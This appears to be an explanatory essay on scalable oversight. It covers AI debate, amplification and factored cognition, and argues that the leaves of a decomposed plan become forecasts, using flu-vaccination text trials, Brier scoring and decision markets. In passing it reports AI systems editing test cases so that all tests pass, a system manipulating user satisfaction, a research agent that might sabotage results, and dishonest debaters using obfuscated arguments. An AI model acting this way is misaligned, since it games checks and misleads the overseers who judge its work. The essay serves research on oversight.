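# Forecasts as the smallest judgments when a plan is broken down for human checking

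## What does a human judge decide at the bottom of a decomposition?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot check directly. Supervision matters because developers train these systems by scoring their attempts at a task and adjusting them to score better. For some tasks a program can do the scoring, as when it counts the points in a game of Go. For many others a person has to judge the attempt, which stops working once the person cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), includes the case of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

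Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, call such tasks "beyond human scale" and give economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. A person might judge an economic policy by watching several years of growth, but a system learns slowly from feedback that arrives so late. Developers then tend to use something easy to measure instead, and a system that optimises that measure hard enough can defeat its purpose. Christiano and colleagues worry about a system that raises users' reported satisfaction by manipulating them. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, point to AI systems that edit the test cases in a programming exercise so that every test passes.

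One family of proposals addresses the problem with decomposition. A person or system splits a hard question into smaller questions whose answers together settle it, and keeps splitting those until the remaining questions are easy enough for a person to answer. UK AISI describes the idea behind these proposals as reducing harder problems to easier ones on which human judgment is reliable. A judgment that isn't split further is called a leaf, and whoever settles it is the judge. Because people have limited time, the judge during training is often a second model that imitates human verdicts.

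### The debate game

The best-known method of this kind is debate, which *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes as a game between two AI systems, conventionally called Alice and Bob.

1. Alice and Bob receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "the winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing".
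5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training adjusts each system to win more often.

After training, developers can skip the debate and simply take the answer from step 2.

The proposal depends on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, a system that gives a false answer will usually lose to an opponent that finds the flaw, and the best policy for both is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim to be tested in each setting.

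Irving and colleagues informally tried debate with people as the two debaters and the judge. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, the judge does not, and each debater may reveal one pixel to the judge during the game. Suppose the picture shows a cat. Alice says so, and says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who must argue for a dog, replies that the dog is playing in grass and the green is a blade of it. Alice answers that grass would also leave green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which Alice reveals. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew how to play.

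Their measured result comes from a simpler, all-machine version, in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. With six pixels chosen at random, it identified the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one each committed to a digit in advance and then took turns choosing the six pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The debaters could choose pixels to mislead the judge but could not lie about what the pixels showed, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well people judge arguments in words. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested human judges on such arguments, using questions about ten scientific and technological discoveries, and found that their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% after debate.

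A debate can be short because it follows only one path through the full case for an answer. That case is a tree of points, counterpoints and replies. With ten sub-claims under each claim and four levels, the tree has 10,000 leaves. The opponent has a strong incentive to steer the debate toward the weakest part of the case. Irving and colleagues compare debate to Go, where the best opening move depends on every possible continuation, yet one game between strong players is evidence about which moves were good.

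They also gave the idea a mathematical form, in which any program that runs quickly (in polynomial time) can take the person's place. If the program only checks finished answers, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If it judges debates between perfect players, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the computation takes. Theorists believe PSPACE is far larger than NP. The proof assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, which real debaters lack. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes reported that, in experiments with people, a dishonest debater could exploit this by splitting an easy question into sub-questions so hard that the honest debater knew there was an error but could not find it. Theorists have spent much of their effort since then on this "obfuscated arguments" problem.

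### Amplification and factored cognition

Irving and colleagues came up with debate while trying to understand amplification, a cooperative method that Christiano and colleagues describe in detail. In amplification, a person gets a question that is too hard for them, asks several copies of the current AI model sub-questions, and uses the replies to write an answer. The model then learns to reproduce these answers, and the next round starts with the improved model. At first the copies answer at random, so the person does all the work. The model learns to answer simple questions first, the person uses those answers to handle slightly harder questions, and the range of questions they can answer grows.

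One of their test tasks shows where the splitting ends. Each item in a list of 64 points to another item, and the question is where someone who starts at item *x* ends up after following the pointers 32 times. The person asks one copy of the model where 16 steps from *x* lead, receives *y*, and asks another copy where 16 steps from *y* lead. The copies learned to handle 16 steps from questions about 8, and so on down to a single step. Single-step questions, which Christiano and colleagues call "primitive questions," need no copy because the answer is in the list and the person receives it at once.

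The method worked on all five toy tasks. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposer for each task, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. However, the decomposer was a hand-written program standing in for a person, and Christiano and colleagues say the experiments give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

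Ought, a non-profit research group, studied the human side of decomposition under the name factored cognition, which means solving a hard problem through many small, mostly independent tasks, each done by someone who does not know the big picture. Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment in which a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can call on 100 equally capable assistants. Each assistant also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that their replies seem instant. Each assistant has 100 assistants too, and so on. In the set-up that Ought built, a participant sees one question in an isolated workspace and can reply, take notes or pose sub-questions, each of which goes to a different participant. The time limit is kept short so that nobody can build up an unspoken understanding of the whole problem. All the reasoning therefore has to appear in the questions and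 answers, where a model can learn to imitate it.

Irving and colleagues regard debate and amplification as roughly equivalent in theory, with one practical difference. In amplification a person has to think of the sub-question that would expose a mistake, while in debate a trained opponent looks for it, which helps when there are too many candidate sub-questions for a person to sift through. Both methods still need someone to judge the smallest sub-questions correctly.

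### A number and a library version

Theorists of debate define a leaf in terms of an oracle, which represents human judgment and which anyone can query but nobody can inspect. Li and colleagues count a claim as a leaf if a single query to the oracle returns the truth about it, and they note that all earlier theoretical work on debate also treats human judgment this way. The definition doesn't specify what such a query looks like in practice, but two examples from the debate literature illustrate it.

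Irving and colleagues use counting primes as an example. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes in a huge range is laborious. Suppose Alice says there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She must also say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to seven, so at least one is wrong, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. Alice then splits that half in the same way.

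| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 7 | 6 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 | 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 3 | 2 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 | 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 2 | 1 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 | 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 1 | 0 | 0 at 14, 1 at 15 | 15 |

Alice now claims that 15 is prime. Until this point the judge has only checked sums, such as 4 + 3 = 7 and 1 + 2 = 3. The judge then divides 15 by 3 and awards the game to Bob. Alice could have put the error at a different number, but because her total was wrong, some number had to be miscounted. Had she said six and split it honestly, Bob would have had no false claim to pursue. The judge saves more work as the range grows. For about a million numbers, the dispute takes twenty halvings, and the judge still tests only one number.

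The other example is closer to ordinary work. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of debate in which one side assigns probabilities to the other's claims. In its example, one AI system writes a large pull request, a proposed change to a body of software, and a second system reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for one input. The coder walks through the function step by step to show that the value is right. The reviewer disputes one step, saying that an outside library does not behave as the coder assumes. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs a different version from the one documented. A person can then decide who is right by looking up which version the production system runs, without having understood the pull request.

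Both leaves already have an answer when the judge turns to them. The judge can find a divisor of fifteen with a little arithmetic and the production system's version number by looking at the system. Neither answer depends on whether anyone looks or on what the debaters, the judge or anyone else does next. The same is true of the pixel in the photograph and the single pointer in the list. Irving and colleagues touch on this condition when they discuss letting debaters reveal parts of something too large for the judge to see. They remark that debate cannot usefully settle whether a coin landed heads or tails if nobody ever reveals the coin.

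An answer can exist and still be hard for a judge to get right. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow it down to one inference: a certain functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, therefore the first functor is unique. Someone who doesn't know what a functor is can see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment whether people do this reliably when an opponent is looking for wording that hides a gap, and they expect the example to make readers uneasy.

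### Good human input

In the theory, the oracle's answer to a leaf is correct by definition. Using debate on a real system means replacing that definition with a claim about how people judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. One of the key assumptions is "good human input", meaning that human judges, or models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach them.

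The assumption matters at one specific step. Buhl and colleagues need to show that a system that plays debate well gives mostly correct answers, but they cannot check those answers directly because nobody knows the correct ones. So they compare debate with an imaginary procedure, M, which writes out every argument and counterargument and puts every leaf to a simulated human judge. M would take far too much computation to run, but debate reaches roughly the same verdict with much less. If the judges are wrong at the leaves, M is wrong, and a debate that works perfectly will reproduce the mistake.

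Buhl and colleagues ask for two bounds, one on how far people's judgments depart systematically from reality and one on how far the simulated judge departs systematically from people's judgments. They do not worry about random errors, which should average out over many rounds of training. Systematic errors do not average out, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can produce such errors. Trial debates could supply some evidence for the bound on people, for instance in mathematics, where researchers can compare verdicts with known answers. Good results there may not carry over to subjects without known answers, however, and Buhl and colleagues do not know how low the error has to be. They expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

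They try to make the judge's task easier by restricting the agent to technical and conceptual questions about AI research. They exclude value judgments because they expect people to be less biased on the questions that remain. It is doubtful that these questions are so easy to judge. Three of the four who wrote the sketch have since joined Aleksandr Bowkis in arguing that alignment research, which the agent is meant to help with, is full of tasks that have no clear criteria of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*).

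UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a companion post to the sketch, states the assumption in a form that researchers could in principle test: people answer wrongly on at most a small fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution. The error rate depends on the distribution, and debaters trained to win may steer toward unusual questions that people rarely see. A judge who is right about 99% of everyday questions could be wrong about most of the leaves if they cluster in the other 1%. The post's partial remedy is to let Bob overrule the judge on up to a fraction ε of questions, so that Alice wins only with an argument that survives that many errors. In the comments, a reader asked how anyone could measure ε without correct answers to compare with. One reply was that for some questions a larger team with more expertise and time will get closer to the truth,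 so its answers can serve as the standard. For the library version this is easy, since someone can always go back and look again.

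## Why do the smallest parts of a plan turn out to be forecasts?

A question about what to do can break down into a forecast, which is a different kind of judgment from checking a prime number or a library version. In an example from Irving and colleagues, someone asks two debaters where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali and is ahead because it sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers, "Expedited passport service only takes two weeks."

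They use the example to explain when a debate should stop. The judge's confidence is a poor guide. After Bob's first answer, the judge may forget about the passport and think Bali is obviously right. After Alice's reply, the judge may settle on Alaska without knowing about the faster passport service. So the debate continues until one debater expects that nothing more they could say would change the judge's mind, and resigns.

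The judge can check part of Bob's last line, because the passport office publishes its processing time. But the traveller needs to know whether an application posted this week will come back before the flight, and that depends on what the office does over the next fortnight. Alice could reply that the office has a backlog, which the judge could check by phone. Bob could then say the staff will clear it by the end of the month, but the judge couldn't confirm that in advance. If the debaters have nothing to add, the judge has to settle the vacation question by estimating what the office will do.

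A forecast is a probability that someone gives to an event whose outcome nobody yet knows. Breaking down a plan tends to end in forecasts because each step depends on a claim about what will happen.

### The parts of a plan step

A step consists of an action, the conditions it needs, and the effect the planner wants. In the vacation example, the action is applying for a passport through the expedited service. The conditions include a complete form, an office that is accepting applications and a working postal service. The effect is that the traveller has the passport before the flight. Recommending the step means claiming that the conditions will hold and that the effect will follow. Both claims are about what happens after the action, but the judge has to assess them before it.

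In symbols, the judge needs a value for

P(outcome | we do X here)

which reads "the probability of the outcome, given that we do X here". This is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if someone takes a given action. The word "do" matters. Suppose that towns whose clinics text their patients have high vaccination rates. Perhaps those clinics send texts because they are well run, and well-run clinics vaccinate more people anyway. In that case the pattern doesn't tell a badly run clinic what it would gain by texting. The word "here" matters too, and causes most of the trouble below. Since the plan competes with other plans and with doing nothing, the judge also needs a forecast of the outcome without X.

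Splitting a step produces more forecasts. Write C for the event that the conditions hold. Then

P(outcome | do X) = P(C | do X) × P(outcome | do X and C) + P(not C | do X) × P(outcome | do X and not C)

Suppose the judge gives the conditions a 90% chance of holding, and gives the passport a 95% chance of arriving in time if they hold and a 20% chance if they don't. The overall chance that the passport arrives in time is then 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. To break down this one forecast, the judge had to make three others.

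For systems that act in the world, Irving and colleagues propose a separate debate for each action, because the system can work out each action only after taking the previous one. This shortens the forecasts somewhat. Once the traveller has applied, the debaters can argue about hotels knowing whether the office accepted the form. The first debate still requires a forecast, because whether the traveller should apply depends on what will probably happen afterwards.

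### A city texts 100,000 patients

A larger example shows how the smallest parts of a plan differ. A city's health department has a list of 100,000 patients with no flu shot on record this autumn. An AI system proposes texting each of them a reminder in October. It predicts that the texts will get 2,000 more of them vaccinated by 31 December, a rise of two percentage points. A second system argues against the plan. The judge works for the department and knows no epidemiology.

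An increase of two percentage points is realistic. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (Milkman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2022) randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients to get one of 22 reminder texts or no text. Over three months, the texts raised pharmacy vaccination by an average of 2.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.8%, which implies a rise from about 29% to about 31%. According to *A guide to megastudies*, all 22 messages led to higher vaccination rates than sending no text. Texts are also cheap. Rhode Island paid less than a penny per message for a COVID vaccine campaign, according to Brown University's *For vaccine text-message campaigns, Brown researchers confirm success is all about timing* (2022).

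The table splits the case for the city's plan into smaller claims. Claim 2.2, for example, is part of claim 2, and 2.2.1 is part of 2.2.

| Claim | Kind of leaf |
|---|---|
| **1** The texts will reach the patients | (split below) |
| 1.1 The department's list shows 100,000 patients with no flu shot | Record |
| 1.2 The list has a working mobile number for each of them | Present fact |
| 1.3 The messaging company will deliver the texts within a day | Repeatable regularity |
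| **2** The texts will raise uptake by two points | (split below) |
| 2.1 Texts raised uptake by two points among Walmart patients | Record |
| 2.2 Patients in this city will respond as the Walmart patients did | (split below) |
| 2.2.1 The city's pharmacies have the vaccine in stock | Present fact |
| 2.2.2 Pharmacies that run out will restock within days | Repeatable regularity |
| 2.2.3 Half of the patients had a flu shot last year, so many are probably willing | Record |
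| 2.2.4 Given all this, patients here will respond as patients there did | One-off response |
| **3** The gain is worth the cost | (split below) |
| 3.1 At a cent each the texts cost $1,000, or 50 cents for each of 2,000 extra shots | Arithmetic |
| 3.2 An extra shot is worth more than 50 cents to the city | Value judgment |

The judge can do the arithmetic, look up the records, and phone a few pharmacies about their stock. These questions already have answers. The value judgment is a different sort of question, but it also involves a forecast, because the worth of a flu shot depends on how bad the flu season is.

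The remaining leaves are about the future, but only some concern events that have happened many times before. The messaging company has delivered a great many texts in the same way, and its logs show how often it failed, while this city's patients will respond to these texts this autumn only once.

That response is a one-off even though 100,000 people each make up their own minds, because they share a vaccine supply, a flu season, the same news and whatever reminders their pharmacies are sending that autumn. Luck in individual decisions cancels out in a group that size. If every patient independently had a 30% chance of getting a shot, the total would usually land within about 300 of 30,000, which is 0.3 points. But trials of similar reminders in different places have produced gains from roughly zero to two and a half points.

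Even the action in a plan can be a forecast. "The city texts 100,000 patients" describes the department's own action if it sends the texts from its own system, but it is a prediction about clinics if the department asks them to send the texts. In *Text messaging reminders for influenza vaccine in primary care*, Herrett, Williamson and colleagues (2016) asked 77 English general practices to text flu reminders to adults under 65 with chronic illnesses. Among the 58 practices whose messages they could track, six sent none, and the median practice texted 21% of its eligible patients. In the comparison group, which had agreed to carry on as usual, 21 of 58 practices texted a reminder to at least one patient. Uptake was 2.62 percentage points higher in the practices asked to send texts (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 5.33). If the city's clinics also texted only 21% of the list, and the texts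 had the same effect on recipients as they did at Walmart, the plan would yield 420 extra shots instead of 2,000.

### It worked there, so will it work here?

Splitting the claim "the texts will raise uptake by two points" gave the judge a record of the earlier Walmart trial and a forecast that this city will respond the same way. The judge can check the record in a minute by reading a summary of the trial. Nearly all the doubt about the original claim is now about the forecast.

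Another round of splitting has the same result. Suppose the system that favours the plan lists the conditions that made the texts work at Walmart, and the judge confirms that each one holds in the city. The system still has to claim that these were the conditions that mattered, and that patients will respond in December if they hold. A longer list can make that claim safer, which is a good reason to keep splitting for a while. But no number of facts about the past and present can establish what will happen next December without a claim that links them to it.

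The rules of debate make this worse. Most of the leaves in the table are checkable, but the opponent steers toward the weakest point, which here is the linking claim. A judge who sees only one leaf of a plan will therefore often see that one.

Policy researchers ran into this gap long before anyone proposed debate between AI systems. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright describes the general problem of using evidence that something was effective in good studies to predict whether it will be effective if we do it. *Evidence alone is not enough* (2012), which she wrote with Jeremy Hardie, uses class sizes as an example. Smaller classes had worked in Tennessee, but the evidence from there did not show what else had to be in place in California. Smaller classes require more teachers and rooms, and California had to ask whether it would have them. Hardie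 and Cartwright call such conditions helping factors. Their second example is a nutrition programme for poor mothers with badly nourished children, which succeeded in Tamil Nadu and failed in Bangladesh.

Which helping factors matter depends on how the measure works. Hardie and Cartwright point out that if security cameras work by deterrence, it may not matter whether courts accept the footage, but there must be enough police nearby to make an arrest likely. So to check the right conditions, a person has to know why the measure worked before. Hardie and Cartwright doubt that a policymaker can stop at establishing that "it worked, on average, there".

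Reminder texts are a good test of how much this matters, because researchers have tried nearly the same message in many places. *A Randomized Trial of Behavioral Nudges Delivered through Text Messages* (2022) compared 19 texts among 74,811 adults who had an appointment in the next three days at one of two health systems in the northeastern US. The texts raised flu vaccination by 1.8 percentage points on average, and one telling patients that a vaccine was "reserved for you" raised it by 3.1. UCLA Health, a large Californian healthcare provider, then used similar wording in monthly reminders. *Text vs Patient Portal Messaging to Improve Influenza Vaccination Coverage* (Szilagyi, Duru and colleagues, 2024) reported the results of that trial, which had 262,085 patients. In the text group 47.2% got vaccinated, compared with 47.1% of those who received no reminders.

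Szilagyi and colleagues also found a condition that could explain the difference. The earlier success came from people with an appointment days away. Among UCLA patients who had an appointment and were still unvaccinated, texts sent just before the visit raised vaccination by 1.6 to 1.8 points, but only about a fifth of the patients were in that group. A debater who knew of this result could turn it into a leaf that the judge can check, namely how many of the city's patients have an appointment this autumn. Appointments don't explain everything, though, because Milkman and colleagues texted pharmacy customers and raised vaccination by two points.

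Part of the explanation may be what each team counted. Milkman and colleagues counted shots given in pharmacies, while the city cares about shots given anywhere. *Scaling Nudges* (Saccardo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) shows how large the difference can be in an earlier trial of COVID vaccine reminders at UCLA Health. Four weeks after the texts, vaccinations at UCLA Health were up by 2.8 points, but vaccinations anywhere in California were up by only 1.0 point. After eight weeks, the statewide gain was 0.05 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The texts seem to have mostly changed when and where people got shots they would have had anyway. The sentence "reminders raised vaccination by 2.8 points" is true, and a judge could confirm it from the record, but it would badly mislead a city that wanted more people vaccinated by the end of the season.

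The Rhode Island campaign failed for reasons that people still dispute. In May 2021 the state texted most of a group of more than 140,000 residents who had been eligible for a COVID vaccine for at least four weeks but had not had one. The researchers used wording that had worked before. Even with the best of their eight messages, only 2.2% of recipients got a shot, compared with 2% of people who received no message. The Brown University researchers blame the timing, since by then vaccines were plentiful and the people keenest to get one already had. In an earlier paper, *Field testing the transferability of behavioural science knowledge on promoting vaccinations*, Saccardo, Dai and colleagues (2024) suggest that the link in the message may also have mattered, and they mention differences in vaccine hesitancy too. The Rhode Island texts linked to a general website listing many places to go,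 while the successful UCLA texts linked to a single place. In their own trial, links to a single place did better by about half a percentage point. Researchers who know the results still have several explanations for them, so a judge who must rule before the texts go out can hardly be sure of having the full list of conditions.

Earlier results often carry over, at least roughly. The 2024 trials covered 314,824 patients, and reminders raised booster uptake by 1.13 percentage points even though many of the patients had already received many messages about COVID vaccines. Stockwell, Stephens Shields and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Behavioral Science Informed COVID and Influenza Vaccine Text Messages*, studied 65,103 American children in a season of low uptake. They found that flu reminders had raised uptake by 2.5 points by 31 December, though the differences between groups had shrunk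 by April. A judge who forecast "some gain, probably under three points" for a new flu campaign would have been about right in most of these places.

Whether such a vague forecast is good enough depends on the decision. At a cent a text, even a gain of 0.1 points would give the city 100 extra shots for $1,000, or $10 each, so it might well send the texts. The vagueness would be a serious problem if the city were choosing between texts and something more expensive, such as opening its clinics on Saturdays.

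### Are factual checks any safer?

Someone could object that this overstates the difference between facts and forecasts. Checking a fact also relies on induction, meaning reasoning from past cases to a new one. A person who reads a version number off the production system trusts the display because such displays have usually been right, and assumes that nobody has updated the system in the last minute. If such reasoning is good enough for the library, it isn't obvious why it should fail for the flu texts.

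The flu trials give this objection a good deal of support. The first leaf in the city's plan is a record showing 100,000 patients with no flu shot. At UCLA, a third of the vaccinated patients got their shot elsewhere, and the hospital knew about them only because it also collected data from a state registry, pharmacies and other health systems. In the English trial, a shot given outside the practice reached the practice's records only if the patient mentioned it. A department that relied on its own clinics' records would put many vaccinated people on its list. The judge can confirm what the list shows, but this doesn't confirm that the patients on it are unvaccinated.

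Some forecasts are safer than any of these checks. If a new bridge held forty tonnes in a test last week, it will almost certainly hold a car tomorrow. Most people would sooner bet on that than on the claim that nobody on the department's list has had a flu shot. So the objection is right that judgments about the past are not always more reliable than forecasts.

The two questions still differ in when the judge can get an answer. If the second debater doubts the list, it can point to the state registry, and the judge can look there before deciding anything. That check could be wrong, but the judge can repeat it or have someone else check in another way. The response to the texts can't be checked until January, when the city has already sent them or decided not to. Irving and colleagues' warning about a coin that nobody reveals applies with more force here, because nobody has tossed the coin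 yet. Some facts about the past are also out of reach. Nobody can now find out how many of the Walmart patients would have had a flu shot if they had never received a text, only estimate it from the group that received none. Such facts are the exception in disputes about code or arithmetic, but in a dispute about a plan the judge meets one at almost every step.

The other difference is how closely the new case resembles past ones. The car is lighter than the load used to test the same bridge, and little has changed in the week since. The messaging company's next delivery resembles its last one almost as closely, so the judge can rely on that forecast even though the outcome is known only later. The city's patients resemble the Walmart patients only in some ways, so the judge has to estimate how much the differences matter, and the effects of similar campaigns have ranged from nothing to two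 and a half points. The judge has far less evidence for the economic policies that Christiano and colleagues mention, because no earlier case had the same policy, country and decade.

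## Can a forecast about an action be checked before the action is taken?

Irving and colleagues remarked that debaters cannot usefully argue about which way a covered coin landed, because they have nothing to show the judge. A judge has the same problem with a forecast about a plan on the day of the decision. But training goes on for a long time, so developers could in principle reward some forecasts later, once they know what happened.

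Alignment researchers call information *accessible* if people can check it, even if only once during training, or if a model that learns to give checkable answers ends up supplying it too, which is known as transfer. We can check a prediction of what Alice will say by listening to her, but we can't check a claim about what she is thinking, even though a model that predicts her words well may contain a detailed picture of her thoughts. Similarly, an engineer can check tomorrow whether a machine broke down, but perhaps never whether one of its parts has hidden damage.

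Forecasts about next year depend mostly on transfer from shorter forecasts, because developers can't wait a year for each piece of feedback. A model trained to predict the next day might learn something like a physical simulation, which could also run for a year, or it might learn shortcuts that work only over a day. A model might also learn to give whatever answer its trainers find believable.

Randomised experiments can check some claims about what would happen if an action were taken. The city with 100,000 unvaccinated patients could text a randomly chosen half of them and compare the halves in January. This works because the city can create both conditions at once. Rhode Island can't go back and send its texts earlier in 2021, so no experiment can check a claim about what earlier texts would have done.

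### What one outcome can prove

Once the outcome is known, a forecast is usually scored with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. If a forecaster gives an event probability *p*, the penalty is (1 − *p*)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't, so lower is better. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.6, and two forecasters give it 0.6 and 0.9. If the event happens, the second forecaster gets the lower penalty, 0.01 against 0.16, even though the first gave the correct probability.

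| Forecast | Penalty if it happens (60%) | Penalty if it doesn't (40%) | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.33 |

If *q* is the true chance, the expected penalty works out as

*q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term is luck, which adds the same amount to every forecaster's penalty. The second is the forecaster's own error, which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A forecaster who wants a low penalty therefore does best to report what she believes. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule with this property strictly proper. A flat payment of $5 to every forecaster doesn't punish honesty, but it isn't strictly proper, because it gives nobody a reason to be careful.

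The property holds on average, but not necessarily for a single outcome. In the table, the forecaster who said 0.9 is the worse one, yet she gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. After ten independent events of this kind she is still ahead about one time in six, and after twenty about one time in twenty. Forecasts that are closer together take more events to tell apart. If the choice is between 0.6 and 0.7, the worse forecaster is still ahead after a hundred events about one time in eight.

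Luck in outcomes matters less for training than for judging a single forecast. A developer who scores thousands of forecasts on thousands of plans can average out the luck, as long as outcomes keep coming in. But if Alice gives a plan a 90% chance of success and Bob gives it 60%, the plan's success doesn't settle which of them was right.

Rare failures need far more evidence, and they are often what a supervisor most wants to know about. If a plan fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 0.01 and *n* = 300, that is about 0.05. This leads to the rule of three, which says that after *n* trials with no failure, a person can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. It therefore takes about 300 clean trials to bound the rate below 1%, and about 30,000 to bound it below one in 10,000. A city that runs one flu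 campaign a year would need 300 years to collect 300 trials. The trials must also be independent and resemble the case at hand.

The Brier score is little help with rare disasters. If a disaster has a 1% chance and a forecaster says 0.1%, her expected penalty is less than 0.0001 higher than if she had said 1%. Sometimes scoring even rewards the wrong answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks a forecaster for the probability that the firm will go bankrupt next quarter. The firm can pay her afterwards only if it survives, in which case zero was the best forecast, so she has an incentive to say zero whatever she believes. The same is true of anyone who forecasts a global catastrophe and expects to collect the reward afterwards.

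### Plans that nobody carries out

So far we have assumed that somebody carries out the plan. If the judge rejects it, the forecast of 2,000 extra flu shots never resolves, so nobody learns whether it was good.

Which outcomes are missing depends on the forecasts. A judge who approves plans with favourable forecasts will discover which forecasts were too optimistic when those plans go ahead and disappoint. Forecasts that were too pessimistic lead to rejection, so their errors stay hidden. Developers who trained a forecasting system only on resolved cases would therefore correct its excessive optimism but not its excessive pessimism.

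One remedy is to ask for forecasts that are conditional on the decision, such as how many people will die if the government mandates masks and how many if it doesn't. The forecast whose condition is met can then be scored. But the difference between the two forecasts need not be the effect of the mandate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reciprocal Scoring* that governments are more likely to mandate masks when an epidemic is severe. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may therefore correctly predict more deaths if a mandate passes.

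The flu texts can show how large the distortion gets. Suppose bad and mild seasons are equally likely. A bad season puts 1,000 of the city's residents in hospital and a mild one 400, and texts would cut either number by 5%. The health department watches early case counts, and it sends the texts in 80% of bad seasons and 20% of mild ones. In the summer someone asks for two forecasts:

- admissions if the department sends texts: 0.8 × 950 + 0.2 × 380 = 836
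- admissions if it doesn't: 0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 400 = 520

Both forecasts are exactly right, and outcomes over the years would confirm them. But a judge who subtracted one from the other would conclude that the texts put 316 people in hospital, when they keep an average of 35 people out of hospital.

Karger and colleagues would instead ask forecasters to suppose that the government adopts the policy immediately, with everything else equal, and to compare that with a baseline forecast. This removes the confusion about why the policy was adopted, but the supposed situation usually never happens, so there is no outcome to score the forecast against.

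### Betting on decisions

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem longest through decision markets. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes using such markets to choose policies. Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and speculators would bet on its future value in two markets, one that applies if a policy passes and one that applies if it doesn't. The market whose condition isn't met would refund its bets. If prices clearly favoured the policy, it would become law.

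Hanson's evidence that speculators forecast well comes from ordinary markets. For example, futures prices for Florida orange juice improve on government weather forecasts, and betting markets beat Hewlett Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales. The bets in those cases did not affect the outcome, but in a decision market they determine which action is taken and therefore which outcome is observed. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that this undermines traders' incentive to be accurate.

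Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy, whichever the market rates more likely to make a profit. The market currently gives solar a 2/3 chance and wind a 2/5 chance. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. The market pays her for improving on the previous forecast, as measured by a scoring rule similar to the Brier score, and cancels the bets on the option the company doesn't choose.

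If she is honest, she lowers the forecast for solar to 1/3. The company then picks wind, where she has improved nothing, and her expected reward is zero. If she corrects solar but also falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar. Her expected reward is then 2/9, because her correction counts and her lie about wind is never tested. Paying her for accuracy thus gives her a reason to steer the company to the worse investment.

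Chen and colleagues prove that a market can avoid this only if every action has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. The market must also divide each score by the probability of choosing the action that was forecast. If the company picks wind one time in twenty, a forecast about wind then earns twenty times the usual score, so its average score is the same as if the company always tried both options. They compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If any question might be graded, and the ones less likely to be graded count for more, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

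The drawback is that the company must sometimes do what it believes to be worse. It can make those occasions as rare as it likes, but the rarer they are, the larger the scores when they happen. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that small probabilities produce highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses for whoever runs the market. An investment firm might accept that, but a supervisor who rejected an AI system's plan because it could cause a disaster can hardly carry it out one time in a thousand to give forecasters a reason to be honest.

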